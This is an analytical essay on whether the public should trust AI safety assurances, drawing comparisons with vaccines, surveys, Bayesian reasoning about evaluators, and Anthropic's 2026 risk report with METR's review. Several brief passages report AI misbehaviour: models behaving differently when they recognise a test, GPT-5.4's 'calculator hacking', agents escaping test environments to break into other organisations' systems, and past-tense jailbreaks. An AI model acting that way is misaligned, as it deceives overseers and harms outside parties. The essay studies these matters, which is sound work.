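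Where criticising the government is risky, some people will also hide their doubts. Researchers can estimate how many with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus one more, such as "I trust the government to control AI". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about 50% agree with the extra statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. If 80% say they agree when asked directly, about 30% may be hiding their doubts. Pew and the World Values Survey asked directly, so we can't tell from their figures how many respondents trusted the government and how many were afraid to say they didn't.

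### What trust in AI means in China

People who answer honestly may still mean different things by trust. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, studied what makes up trust in chatbots and similar tools. They wrote 14 statements, revised them after a small survey and 68 interviews at a high school, and put them to 934 Chinese adults online in December 2025. They then used factor analysis to find statements that the same people tended to agree with.

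Ten statements remained, in three groups. The first group was about trusting AI because it was capable and understood what people needed, the second was about trusting it because it seemed caring and socially skilled, and the third was about whether explanations and sources would make people trust it more. Lai and colleagues had also written two statements about honesty, but dropped them because people answered them much as they answered the statements about capability. If people infer a chatbot's honesty from its competence, a more fluent model could seem more truthful without being so.

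None of the ten statements mentions a developer or a regulator, so someone could score high on this scale and still reject a developer's safety assurance, just as Ruth, the bookkeeper, relies on her assistant without trusting its maker. In the interviews, people mostly treated privacy, copyright and accountability as matters for companies and platforms. But these concerns could also affect trust in AI itself, and one person distrusted AI in general because artists' work had been used without permission to train it.

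The third group of statements doesn't fit well in a measure of trust, because even a thorough sceptic could agree with "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". People who agreed more with these statements used AI less often, once Lai and colleagues had accounted for the other two groups of statements. The study also can't explain why confidence in AI is high across China as a whole, because its respondents were 29 years old on average, two thirds had degrees, and all had heard of generative AI.

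Lai and colleagues also analysed posts from 2023 and 2024 on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Of the posts about misinformation and deepfakes, 83% were negative, while posts about governance and regulation were mostly neutral. Weibo removes posts that the authorities object to, so the neutral tone is only weak evidence that people were satisfied with the rules.

### Age, gender and education

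In June 2026, for the first time, a majority of Americans under 30 (55%, up from 31% in 2021) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Concern among older Americans rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, but concern among young adults kept rising. Over the last two years, young adults have also become much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

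| Age | Mainly concerned, 2024 | Mainly concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Concern and the expectation of job losses both rose most among the youngest adults, who have most of their working lives ahead of them. Among people over 65, more came to expect job losses but concern did not rise, perhaps because few of them have a job to lose. This pattern is consistent with fear for one's own work driving the rise in concern. But the table compares only four age groups, and the young people who became concerned may not be the same ones who came to expect job losses. Pew has also found that young adults largely expect AI to reduce creativity and human connection, which may contribute to their concern.

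Elsewhere, young people have often been less worried about AI than their elders. In Pew's 2025 survey, older adults were more likely to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Being young doesn't by itself make people wary of AI, so a company that designed its assurances for young Americans might misjudge young Greeks.

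Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in many of the countries, including Britain (47% to 32%). In about half the countries, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned. The direction has been more consistent so far than it was for vaccine hesitancy. But in several countries less educated people were also less likely to answer, which makes the comparison less reliable.

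### People whom automated systems have harmed

Some people have already suffered because officials trusted a computer. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his photo to an image of the thief. Most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match are Black. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Its risk-scoring system had used foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

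No study seems to have measured how far either case lowered trust in other AI systems, the way Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann did for vaccines. A researcher could compare changes in trust between Dutch parents who received the benefit and similar parents who did not. The study would need separate questions about the software and the tax authority, because a family might blame the officials and have no opinion of the software.

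The brother of Ruth's colleague Samira lost his housing benefit when an automated system wrongly flagged him for fraud. Both women hear the maker of their AI assistant say that the risk of catastrophe is low. Samira might believe this but think it doesn't address the everyday errors she cares about, in which case the company could publish evidence about those errors. Or she might doubt the company because she remembers officials calling the benefits system reliable too. More evidence from the company would then do little good, because she would doubt that as well.

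### Working through the community

Vaccine programmes have often met doubts like Samira's. In 2003, the authorities in Kano, in northern Nigeria, stopped polio vaccination after religious leaders claimed that the vaccine caused infertility. Many people there remembered a 1996 trial in which Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children with meningitis, some of whom died. Assurances from international health bodies did not end the boycott. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004, after Nigerian scientists and Muslim leaders travelled abroad to see the vaccine tested and the state found a supplier in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country.

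People in Kano had a say, through their own representatives, in who tested the polio vaccine and where it came from, which is more than hearing the official message from someone familiar. But polio was spreading to other countries and Kano was under heavy pressure to accept the vaccine, so nobody can tell how much the tests and the new supplier mattered. The trial in Oakland, where Black doctors persuaded more Black men to accept a flu vaccine, is better evidence that a shared background can help, though it involved doctors and not community groups.

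No trial seems to have tested community partnership for assurances about AI. A trial could randomly assign towns to two groups. In one group, a local organisation in each town, such as a tenants' association or a mosque, would pick the evaluator and the questions. In the other, the company would send out the same findings itself. The trial should include a system that had failed its evaluation as well as one that had passed. If the local organisations made people more willing to use both, partnership would have raised trust without bringing it closer in line with the evaluation results.

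## Where does the comparison with vaccines break down?

Some findings about vaccination may not apply to AI systems. Vaccine researchers mostly study products that have passed large trials, hold a licence and have the support of most specialists, and AI systems differ on all these points. Lessons from one may still help with the other, because both depend on institutions that many people distrust.

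### The case for the comparison

Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, made the strongest case for the comparison in a July 2026 column for Project Syndicate. The share of Americans who considered vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. Woods argues that this was caused less by new scientific evidence than by falling trust in institutions, sources of information and the way authorities manage vaccines. Many sceptics believe that drug companies put profit before safety, that the industry controls its regulators and that nobody is honest about side effects.

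Woods sees similar doubts forming about AI. Most people can judge its safety only by what they think of those who develop and regulate it. Only 39% of Americans trust their government to do what is right, compared with at least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where the public is more excited about AI. She concludes that technology companies harm themselves when they weaken government, and should help build regulation that works.

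The fall from 64% to 40% doesn't show why people changed their minds. Someone who has never seen a case of measles may think the vaccine less important while still trusting everybody involved, which would be complacency rather than a loss of confidence. The four countries are also a selection. Australia would not have fitted the pattern, since most Australians trust their country to regulate AI, yet about half are mainly concerned about it. Pearson (2026) argues in *The Surprising Truth About Trust in Science* that the data do not support the common belief that trust in science has collapsed. Woods could still be right, because people can lose faith in a government or a drug company without losing faith in science.

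*Trust, in vaccines and AI, is earned only with evidence* (BMJ, August 2026) makes the same comparison but, as its title suggests, puts more weight on evidence. The evidence that an AI model is safe differs in kind from the evidence that a vaccine is safe.

### What trials and tests can show

In the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, researchers gave about half of some 43,000 volunteers the vaccine and the rest a placebo. In the placebo group, 162 people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups on the illness that people wanted to avoid.

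An AI safety test usually has no such comparison. Evaluators give a model a set of prompts or tasks, count the harmful responses and infer how it will behave with millions of users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, warns of a gap between performance in these tests and real-world behaviour. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when somebody rephrases it in the past tense.

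Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a perfect test result should lower the estimated chance that a model is bad. Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, thinks a new model is equally likely to be a bad one, which responds harmfully to one prompt in 100, or a better one, which does so half as often. The model then answers 520 test prompts, the number in one well-known public test, without a harmful response. By Kaur's formula, the chance that it is the bad kind falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the bad kind responds harmfully to only one prompt in 1,000, the same result lowers the chance to just 44%, and at one in 100,000 the chance stays almost at 50%.

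A bigger test would help only up to a point. If the bad model's rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response would not halve the odds that Ruth has the bad model. Tests of a practical size can therefore support assurances about common failures but not about very rare ones. Kaur notes that a skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts if it usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against safe ones. But evaluators would first have to know how reliably the attack separates the two, which is hard when nobody has yet seen the failure they are looking for.

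Vaccine trials, like tests of AI systems, miss rare harms because they cover too few cases. A trial that gives a vaccine to 20,000 people has about an 82% chance of missing a side effect that strikes one person in 100,000. American agencies learned of the blood clots linked to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine only after millions of people had received it, but they were able to pause vaccination after six cases. An AI developer can also learn from small failures in use, but it can't wait for six catastrophes before it acts.

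People in a vaccine trial usually don't know whether they received the vaccine or the placebo, because knowing might change how they behave. Hiding a test from an AI model is harder. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that if a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, the results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. From these replies, they estimated how common 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be after release. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Models also showed signs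 of suspecting a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use.

The method's predicted rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the true rates. But for one form of cheating by GPT-5.4, which the researchers call "calculator hacking", the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the true rate was 35.2. The researchers also expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if these occurred in at least about three in 100,000 replies, so the method has the same difficulty with very rare harms as Kaur's simple tests.

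In the British and American trial on how to describe side effects, people became more willing to take a vaccine when they saw its risk next to the risk of dying in a motor accident. An AI company could honestly make such a comparison for a common error it had measured, but not for a catastrophe, because it has no measured rate for one.

### Products that keep changing

A vaccine maker needs a regulator's agreement before making any important change to a licensed vaccine, whereas an AI company can change its model from one week to the next. Customers can also use the model in ways nobody has tested. Researchers can run randomised trials of AI, for instance by giving half of a group of nurses an AI assistant, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the results may not carry over to a different model, a different task or people with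 less experience of AI.

Williams and colleagues found that 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that it would behave like its predecessor. So a model's record is some guide to the next version, but not a dependable one. The rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time.

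Manufacturers also update flu vaccines each year to match the strains in circulation, and regulators don't demand a new trial with thousands of people each time. People who accept this are trusting a process more than a particular product, and they could reasonably do the same for small updates to an AI model. But an updated flu vaccine still does the same job, whereas a new generation of AI may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, such as break into a well-defended network.

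Americans' lasting confidence in childhood vaccines is a poor guide to whether they will trust AI, since few models stay in use long enough to build a similar reputation.

### Who decides on release

Companies generally can't sell a vaccine until a regulator has licensed it. The United States has no such law for AI. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. An article in Just Security argues that the government would have needed a statute to create one lawfully, and the order invoked none.

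Officials have nevertheless held models back. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly did not get permission for a wide release until July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. The center often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already reached the same conclusion in June.

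Even if they are right, this licence is of little use to the public. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The order also based the choice of models on their cyber capabilities, so officials might not have checked whether a released model gives dangerous health advice. A parent can find out what standards a vaccine had to meet to get its licence, but Ruth can't do the same for her assistant, which may not have had to meet any.

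The European Union has clearer powers, though it doesn't license models before release either. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to require its developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if they fail.

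Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at each company escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The EU's AI law exempts research, so some lawyers doubt that it covers these incidents. Requiring a licence before release, as for vaccines, might not have prevented them, because the agents did the damage during testing.

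In December 2020, American regulators allowed the first COVID-19 vaccines under emergency authorisations, which require less evidence than a full licence. But the manufacturers still had to submit the results of large trials, and outside advisers discussed them in public. This process was stricter than a voluntary framework, and the public could follow it.

Betsch and colleagues asked people whether public authorities decide about vaccines in the community's interest. Americans asked the same question about AI would first have to guess whether any authority had made decisions about it. The link between confidence in authorities and vaccination is therefore a weak basis for predicting how people will respond to an assurance that an AI system is safe.

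### Disagreement among experts

The Czech researchers raised vaccination by showing people that 89% of doctors trusted the approved vaccines. Nobody could honestly produce a similar chart for advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. An accurate chart of expert opinion might justifiably leave people more worried.

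Experts agree more on narrower claims. Most would probably accept that a particular chatbot rarely gives abusive replies if a large test showed it. An AI company could publish their agreement, but it would mislead people if it let them think the experts also agreed about catastrophic risks.

Vaccines have also lost some of their official support. On August 10, 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a new childhood vaccine schedule and for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into separate injections. Mogensen, in *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule*, points out that decades of research had shown the combined vaccine to be safe and effective. Associated Press' *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026) notes that the order went against medical groups' guidance. Researchers quoted in The BMJ expect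 the order to reduce both vaccination and trust.

In the vaccine dispute, a government disagrees with most specialists. Parents can still ask their own doctor, and most doctors will give the same answer. Specialists in advanced AI disagree with each other, so a second opinion may just add to the confusion. The Annenberg survey, in which nearly half of Americans would not pick a side when the CDC and pediatricians disagreed, may be a better guide to AI than the Czech experiment.

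### Who bears the risk and who can refuse

Someone who has a measles vaccine also protects the people around them, including babies too young to have it, though a few vaccines, such as the one against tetanus, protect only the person who has them. Accepting an AI company's assurance, by contrast, may expose other people to risk. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

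Suppose an AI model saves each of its million users £500 a year, or £500 million in all. It also has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost a country of 70 million people £100 billion. The expected cost is £1 billion a year, twice the total benefit. But each person's share of that cost is only about £14, so each user is about £486 better off with the model and has good reason to accept it. Measles vaccination has the opposite problem, in that too few people may accept it because each of them bears the inconvenience but shares the benefit with everyone else.

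Accepting an AI model can also help others. In June, Trump ordered officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use AI to defend their computers. If a hospital rejected a good defensive tool because its managers distrusted the developer, its patients could suffer. Whether acceptance helps or harms others depends on the system and how it is used, so the appeal to collective responsibility that makes sense for measles vaccination could mislead people about AI.

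People can also refuse most vaccines, although American states require certain ones for school and health workers may lose their jobs for refusing one. The August order also put pressure on states to weaken their requirements, according to *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026). Samira's brother had no comparable choice when an automated system wrongly flagged him for benefit fraud. He could appeal the decision, but he couldn't have asked the benefits office to handle his case without the software.

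When a government or an employer chooses an AI system, the people it affects can express their distrust only by complaining, going to court or voting. Counting how many people turn up, as researchers did in the vaccine reminder trials, is therefore a poor measure of acceptance, and support for regulation is a more useful one.

### A product that can argue for itself

An AI assistant can discuss its own safety with millions of users, whereas doctors and officials have to do this for vaccines.

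No experiment in this literature has tested how well an AI system can vouch for itself, but *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared AI with a clinician as a source of medical advice. In July 2025, 1,502 Americans read three conversations in which a fictional person asked about eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to hospital with chest discomfort, or freezing her eggs. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that the adviser was a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The first two columns of ratings below come from the conversations about cholesterol and chest discomfort.

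| Adviser | Advice is credible (1 to 5) | Patient should follow it (1 to 4) | Adviser is competent (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

People preferred the human nurse, but only slightly when judging whether the patient should follow the advice. Describing the AI nurse as specially trained in medicine gave it no advantage over ChatGPT. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't identify the adviser. People may pay less attention in everyday life, in which case the source would matter even less.

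Whether the advice fitted people's expectations mattered about as much. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, and advice that was accurate but surprising scored 3.12. The gap was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for cholesterol (0.20). If people judge assurances the same way, a chatbot could gain credibility by telling users what they already believe about its safety.

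Landrum and colleagues also measured participants' scepticism of medicine by asking, for example, how far they agreed that home remedies are often better than prescribed ones. More sceptical people tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was only 0.18, so scepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in these ratings, and there was no such link for ChatGPT. Sceptics also rated the human nurse as slightly less honest and well-meaning. They seemed to find her less competent too, but that link could be due to chance. The researchers had not predicted any of these results, so another team should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

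If the pattern holds, AI could appeal to some of the people who are hardest for vaccine programmes to reach. Landrum and colleagues suggest that these people may see AI as independent of the medical establishment. A company could exploit that perception, since its chatbot might seem independent while repeating the company's own safety assurances.

The participants only read the advice, which the researchers had written for all three advisers. A conversation might be more persuasive. Many students in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed an AI adviser they had talked to even though they knew it had been wrong before. But users might be more suspicious of a chatbot that defended itself.

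A company could train its chatbot to describe its own faults accurately. Users might then trust it more, because it would seem to speak against its maker's interest. But they couldn't tell an honest chatbot from one that admitted small faults and concealed large ones, so they would still need evidence from someone other than the chatbot or its maker.

### Genetically modified food, nuclear power and aviation

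Genetically modified food shows that agreement among experts doesn't guarantee public acceptance. Woods notes that about 88% of scientists in one American survey considered it safe, but only 37% of Americans agreed in 2014 and 27% in 2020, though the two polls may have worded the question differently. The first modified crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers had little reason to accept even a small risk. AI users often do see a benefit, which makes modified food a better comparison for people who bear AI's risks without using it, such as an illustrator who loses work to an image generator.

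Nuclear power resembles advanced AI more closely than vaccines do in who bears the risk. A serious accident is rare and harms people who never agreed to the risk, and a few years without one can't rule it out. Woods cites Germany, which closed all its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. But Germany had decided on a phase-out about a decade earlier, and France kept most of its plants running after Fukushima, so the accident alone does not explain the closures. Nuclear power is a poorer guide to how people respond to official approval, because reactors need a licence and don't change from week to week.

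Aviation is a better comparison than vaccines for products that change. Boeing added new flight-control software to the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft that airlines had flown for decades. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The American regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing employees, much as AI evaluators often depend on what a developer shows them. But airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and public investigators examine serious crashes, so passengers can judge safety from a long record. Nobody has a comparable record for the risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe.

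## When is it reasonable to reject an assurance?

It is reasonable to reject an assurance if the speaker would probably have given it whether or not it was true, or if the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the product's benefits. Most people can't check the evidence that an AI system is safe, but they can often find out who is vouching for it, what that person stands to gain, and whether that person has ever refused to vouch for a system. Philosophers have asked which of these clues a non-expert should rely on, and simple probability shows how much difference the clues can make.

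### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people should aim to place their trust well rather than to trust more, because it is a mistake either to trust a dishonest person or to distrust an honest one. In a 2013 talk she added that trust concerns particular tasks. She might trust a certain teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

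O'Neill also doubted that publishing more information would help much, because outsiders often can't assess it and organisations that fear exposure may write more guardedly. She preferred scrutiny by independent people with enough time and experience to judge the work. She also thought organisations could show they deserve trust by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back anything a customer doesn't like. An AI company could do this by accepting legal liability for harm its model causes, since a false assurance would then cost it money.

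Busuioc and Maggetti (2026), whom Flanders and Nungsari cite, likewise reject maximising trust as a goal and favour calibrated trust. Nobody can yet measure how trustworthy a company is about catastrophic risk, so nobody can say exactly how much to trust it. But a campaign or a label can still be judged by whether it makes people readier to reject bad systems as well as to accept good ones.

Maya Goldenberg, also a philosopher, defends some distrust of vaccines in her 2021 book *Vaccine Hesitancy*. She argues that hesitancy stems from parents' distrust of the institutions behind the vaccine, whereas experts often say that parents don't know the facts, reason badly or have turned against expertise. Some parents have grounds for their distrust, such as racism in medicine or drug companies' influence over research. Repeating the facts does little to reassure parents who doubt the people supplying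 them.

This account fits Nyhan's trial, in which correcting a false belief did not make parents more willing to vaccinate, and the fall in vaccination in Pakistan after the CIA's ruse. But it explains less about parents who skip a vaccine because they have never seen measles or can't easily reach a clinic. Good reasons to distrust a company also don't prove that its product is dangerous. A parent who distrusts a manufacturer can still check whether regulators in several countries with different interests have approved the vaccine.

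### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't follow the reasoning of two disagreeing experts could reasonably choose between them. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, how qualified judges such as licensing bodies assess each one's expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

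A novice can't tell whether a technical argument is sound, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman knew this was an imperfect guide, because a quick and confident debater can be wrong.

Agreement among experts can mislead too. If a guru has a thousand followers who repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Ten newspapers that report a company's safety claim without checking it therefore give readers no more reason to believe it than one would.

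Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't predict the next eclipse, but can look up at the predicted time and see whether the astronomer was right. A novice can't test claims about catastrophic risk from AI this way, and so has to look at how a company's smaller, checkable claims have turned out.

### People who profit from doubt

Telling the public that distrust can be reasonable may help those who spread doubt for their own ends. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how a few scientists helped industries challenge the evidence on smoking, acid rain and global warming. On smoking, they only needed the public to think that scientists were still undecided, and did not have to prove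 that cigarettes were safe.

There was a similar problem with vaccines. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper started the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. He had not disclosed that he was being paid by lawyers who hoped to sue the vaccine's manufacturers. The Lancet, which had published the paper, retracted it in 2010.

When tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence that smoking was dangerous, they were in effect assuring the public that it was safe, and the public would have been right to distrust them. An AI company could use the same tactic by stressing how uncertain the evidence against its models is. Teaching people to defer to whoever sounds authoritative would not protect them from this.

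People can apply Goldman's signs to those who spread doubt as well as to those who offer reassurance. Wakefield does badly on two of them, his interests and his agreement with other specialists. In 1998 parents could have learned that few specialists agreed with him, but his funding came to light only years later, after a journalist investigated. The signs can therefore fail when somebody hides the relevant facts. Asking doubters what evidence would change their minds also helps. Somebody who would distrust an AI company no matter what tests or evaluators found has not calibrated their trust, even if the company deserves the distrust.

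### What a "safe" verdict is worth

People can use Bayes' rule to work out how much new evidence should change their estimate of a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 of every 1,000 AI systems are safe, so a given system has a 90% chance of being safe before its developer says anything. Developers call 95% of the safe systems safe, but also 80% of the unsafe ones. They therefore give assurances for 855 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones. About 91% of these 935 systems are safe, so an assurance barely changes the estimate.

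An independent evaluator calls 90% of safe systems safe, but only 20% of unsafe ones. Given 900 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, it approves 810 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, so about 98% of the systems it approves are safe. It approves fewer safe systems than the developer does, but its approval is stronger evidence of safety because it is much more willing to call an unsafe system unsafe. If the developer also called only 20% of unsafe systems safe, about 98% of the systems it approved would be safe too.

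The evaluator's approval is weaker evidence of safety if the evaluator depends on the developer for its next contract and starts to approve 60% of unsafe systems. A developer can also obtain a misleading approval from honest evaluators. It could consult ten whose mistakes are independent and publish only a favourable report. If the system is unsafe, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will approve it.

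| Who calls the system safe | How often, if it is safe | How often, if it is unsafe | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 95% | 80% | 91% |
| Independent evaluator | 90% | 20% | 98% |
| Evaluator who wants the next contract | 90% | 60% | 93% |
| At least one of ten honest evaluators | almost 100% | 89% | 91% |

A reader who sees one good report and doesn't know about the other nine evaluators will think the chance is 98%, but the report is no better evidence than the developer's own word. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from seeking out favourable auditors in this way. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry.

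A veto over publication has a different effect. If the developer hires only one evaluator and would have blocked a bad report, a good report still raises the estimated probability that the system is safe from 90% to 98%, because the veto doesn't make an honest evaluator more likely to write one for an unsafe system. But if the evaluator were free to announce that it would not call the system safe, the estimate would fall from 90% to 53%. With a veto, people hear nothing and may assume that nobody evaluated the system.

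Someone can agree with an evaluator that a system is 98% likely to be safe and still reasonably oppose its release. If the system would do 100 times as much harm if unsafe as it would do good if safe, accepting it makes sense only when the chance that it is safe is above about 99%.

### Why conditional trust keeps regulators honest

Whether people believe an assurance can also affect how safe the next system is. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others in their group who are doing better instead of working out the best strategy.

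The game has three groups. Users decide whether to trust and use an AI system. Developers decide whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe. Regulators decide whether to pay for setting and enforcing rules. Users gain more from a safe system than from an unsafe one, which may leave them worse off. Developers earn money only if people use their product, and pay a penalty if a regulator that enforces the rules catches them selling an unsafe one. Regulators also get their funding only when people use AI.

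The table gives a regulator's payoff when the developer behaves safely, using values from the researchers' simulations. The regulator receives 4 units of funding, and enforcement costs either 0.5 units (cheap) or 5 units (expensive).

| Users | Enforces cheaply | Enforces at high cost | Does not enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust whatever the regulator does | 3.5 | −1 | 4 |
| Trust only if the regulator is effective | 3.5 | −1 | 0 |

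If users trust unconditionally, a regulator keeps its funding whether or not it enforces anything, so it does better by skimping on enforcement, and other regulators copy it. Developers no longer fear a penalty and stop paying for safety. Users go on using unsafe AI if it is still better for them than no AI, but if it harms them, they eventually give up on AI altogether.

If users trust only effective regulators, a regulator that stops enforcing the rules loses all its funding, so it is better off enforcing them. Developers are then better off building safe products, because the penalty for an unsafe product is larger than the cost of safety. Users can keep trusting because regulators are enforcing the rules.

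Alalawi and colleagues also modelled governments that reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In some simulations, this produced a cycle. Regulators enforced the rules until developers complied. They then had no one left to catch and stopped enforcing, so unsafe developers returned. Conditional trust avoids this because a regulator has to stay effective to keep its funding, even when every developer complies.

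In this model, blanket distrust works no better than blind trust. With the same values, enforcing the rules when developers already comply is worthwhile for a regulator only if more than one in eight users would trust an effective regulator. Even if every regulator enforces the rules, safe development is worthwhile for developers only if more than a third of users would. This supports the worry about people who spread doubt, since a campaign that persuaded almost everyone to distrust all regulators would remove the incentive to regulate well.

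Conditional trust also doesn't help when enforcement is expensive. At a cost of 5, a regulator loses money by enforcing even if every user would reward it, so it doesn't enforce. Conditional users then avoid AI, including unsafe systems that would still have done them some good. Alalawi and colleagues note that testing the most advanced models is already costly, and suggest that governments should build their own capacity to test them.

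The model is theoretical and isn't evidence of how people behave. It assumes that users can't choose between AI systems, that developers don't race one another, and that conditional users know without any effort which regulators are effective. *Trust or Check?* (2026) presents a related model that treats trust as checking less often and accounts for the effort of checking. It finds that checking has to be easy if users are to calibrate their trust, and that companies can otherwise shift more and more risk onto them. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could reduce the effort by telling the public which regulators do their job. In the United States, even they would struggle to judge this, because the government has not published its framework for testing AI models.

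### Anthropic's claim and METR's review

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models at "low" as of July 15, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

METR published its review in October. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Goldman's signs can help a reader who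 understands none of the technical detail evaluate these findings.

Anthropic and METR agreed on the risk report's conclusion but not on how well the report supported it. A non-expert can see that METR's reason for agreeing depends on how capable the models are, so it may not hold for later ones. Anthropic admitted some difficulty in measuring capability. In the report, as quoted by Axios, the company was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

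METR's agreement is some evidence for Anthropic's assessment, but the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could have missed whatever Anthropic had missed. They also said, in effect, that they might have reached the same verdict if the risk had been higher. In terms of the Bayes example, METR might call well over 20% of unsafe systems safe. The risk report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but praise from a model that Anthropic trained would add very little evidence.

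AI auditors, unlike accountants, are not licensed. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Three of their many co-authors worked at METR, which suggests that few people in this field are available to judge the others.

**Interests.** Anthropic has a great deal to gain from a low risk rating because it sells the models and, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has filed to offer its shares to the public. METR's interests are harder to judge. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR, 2026).

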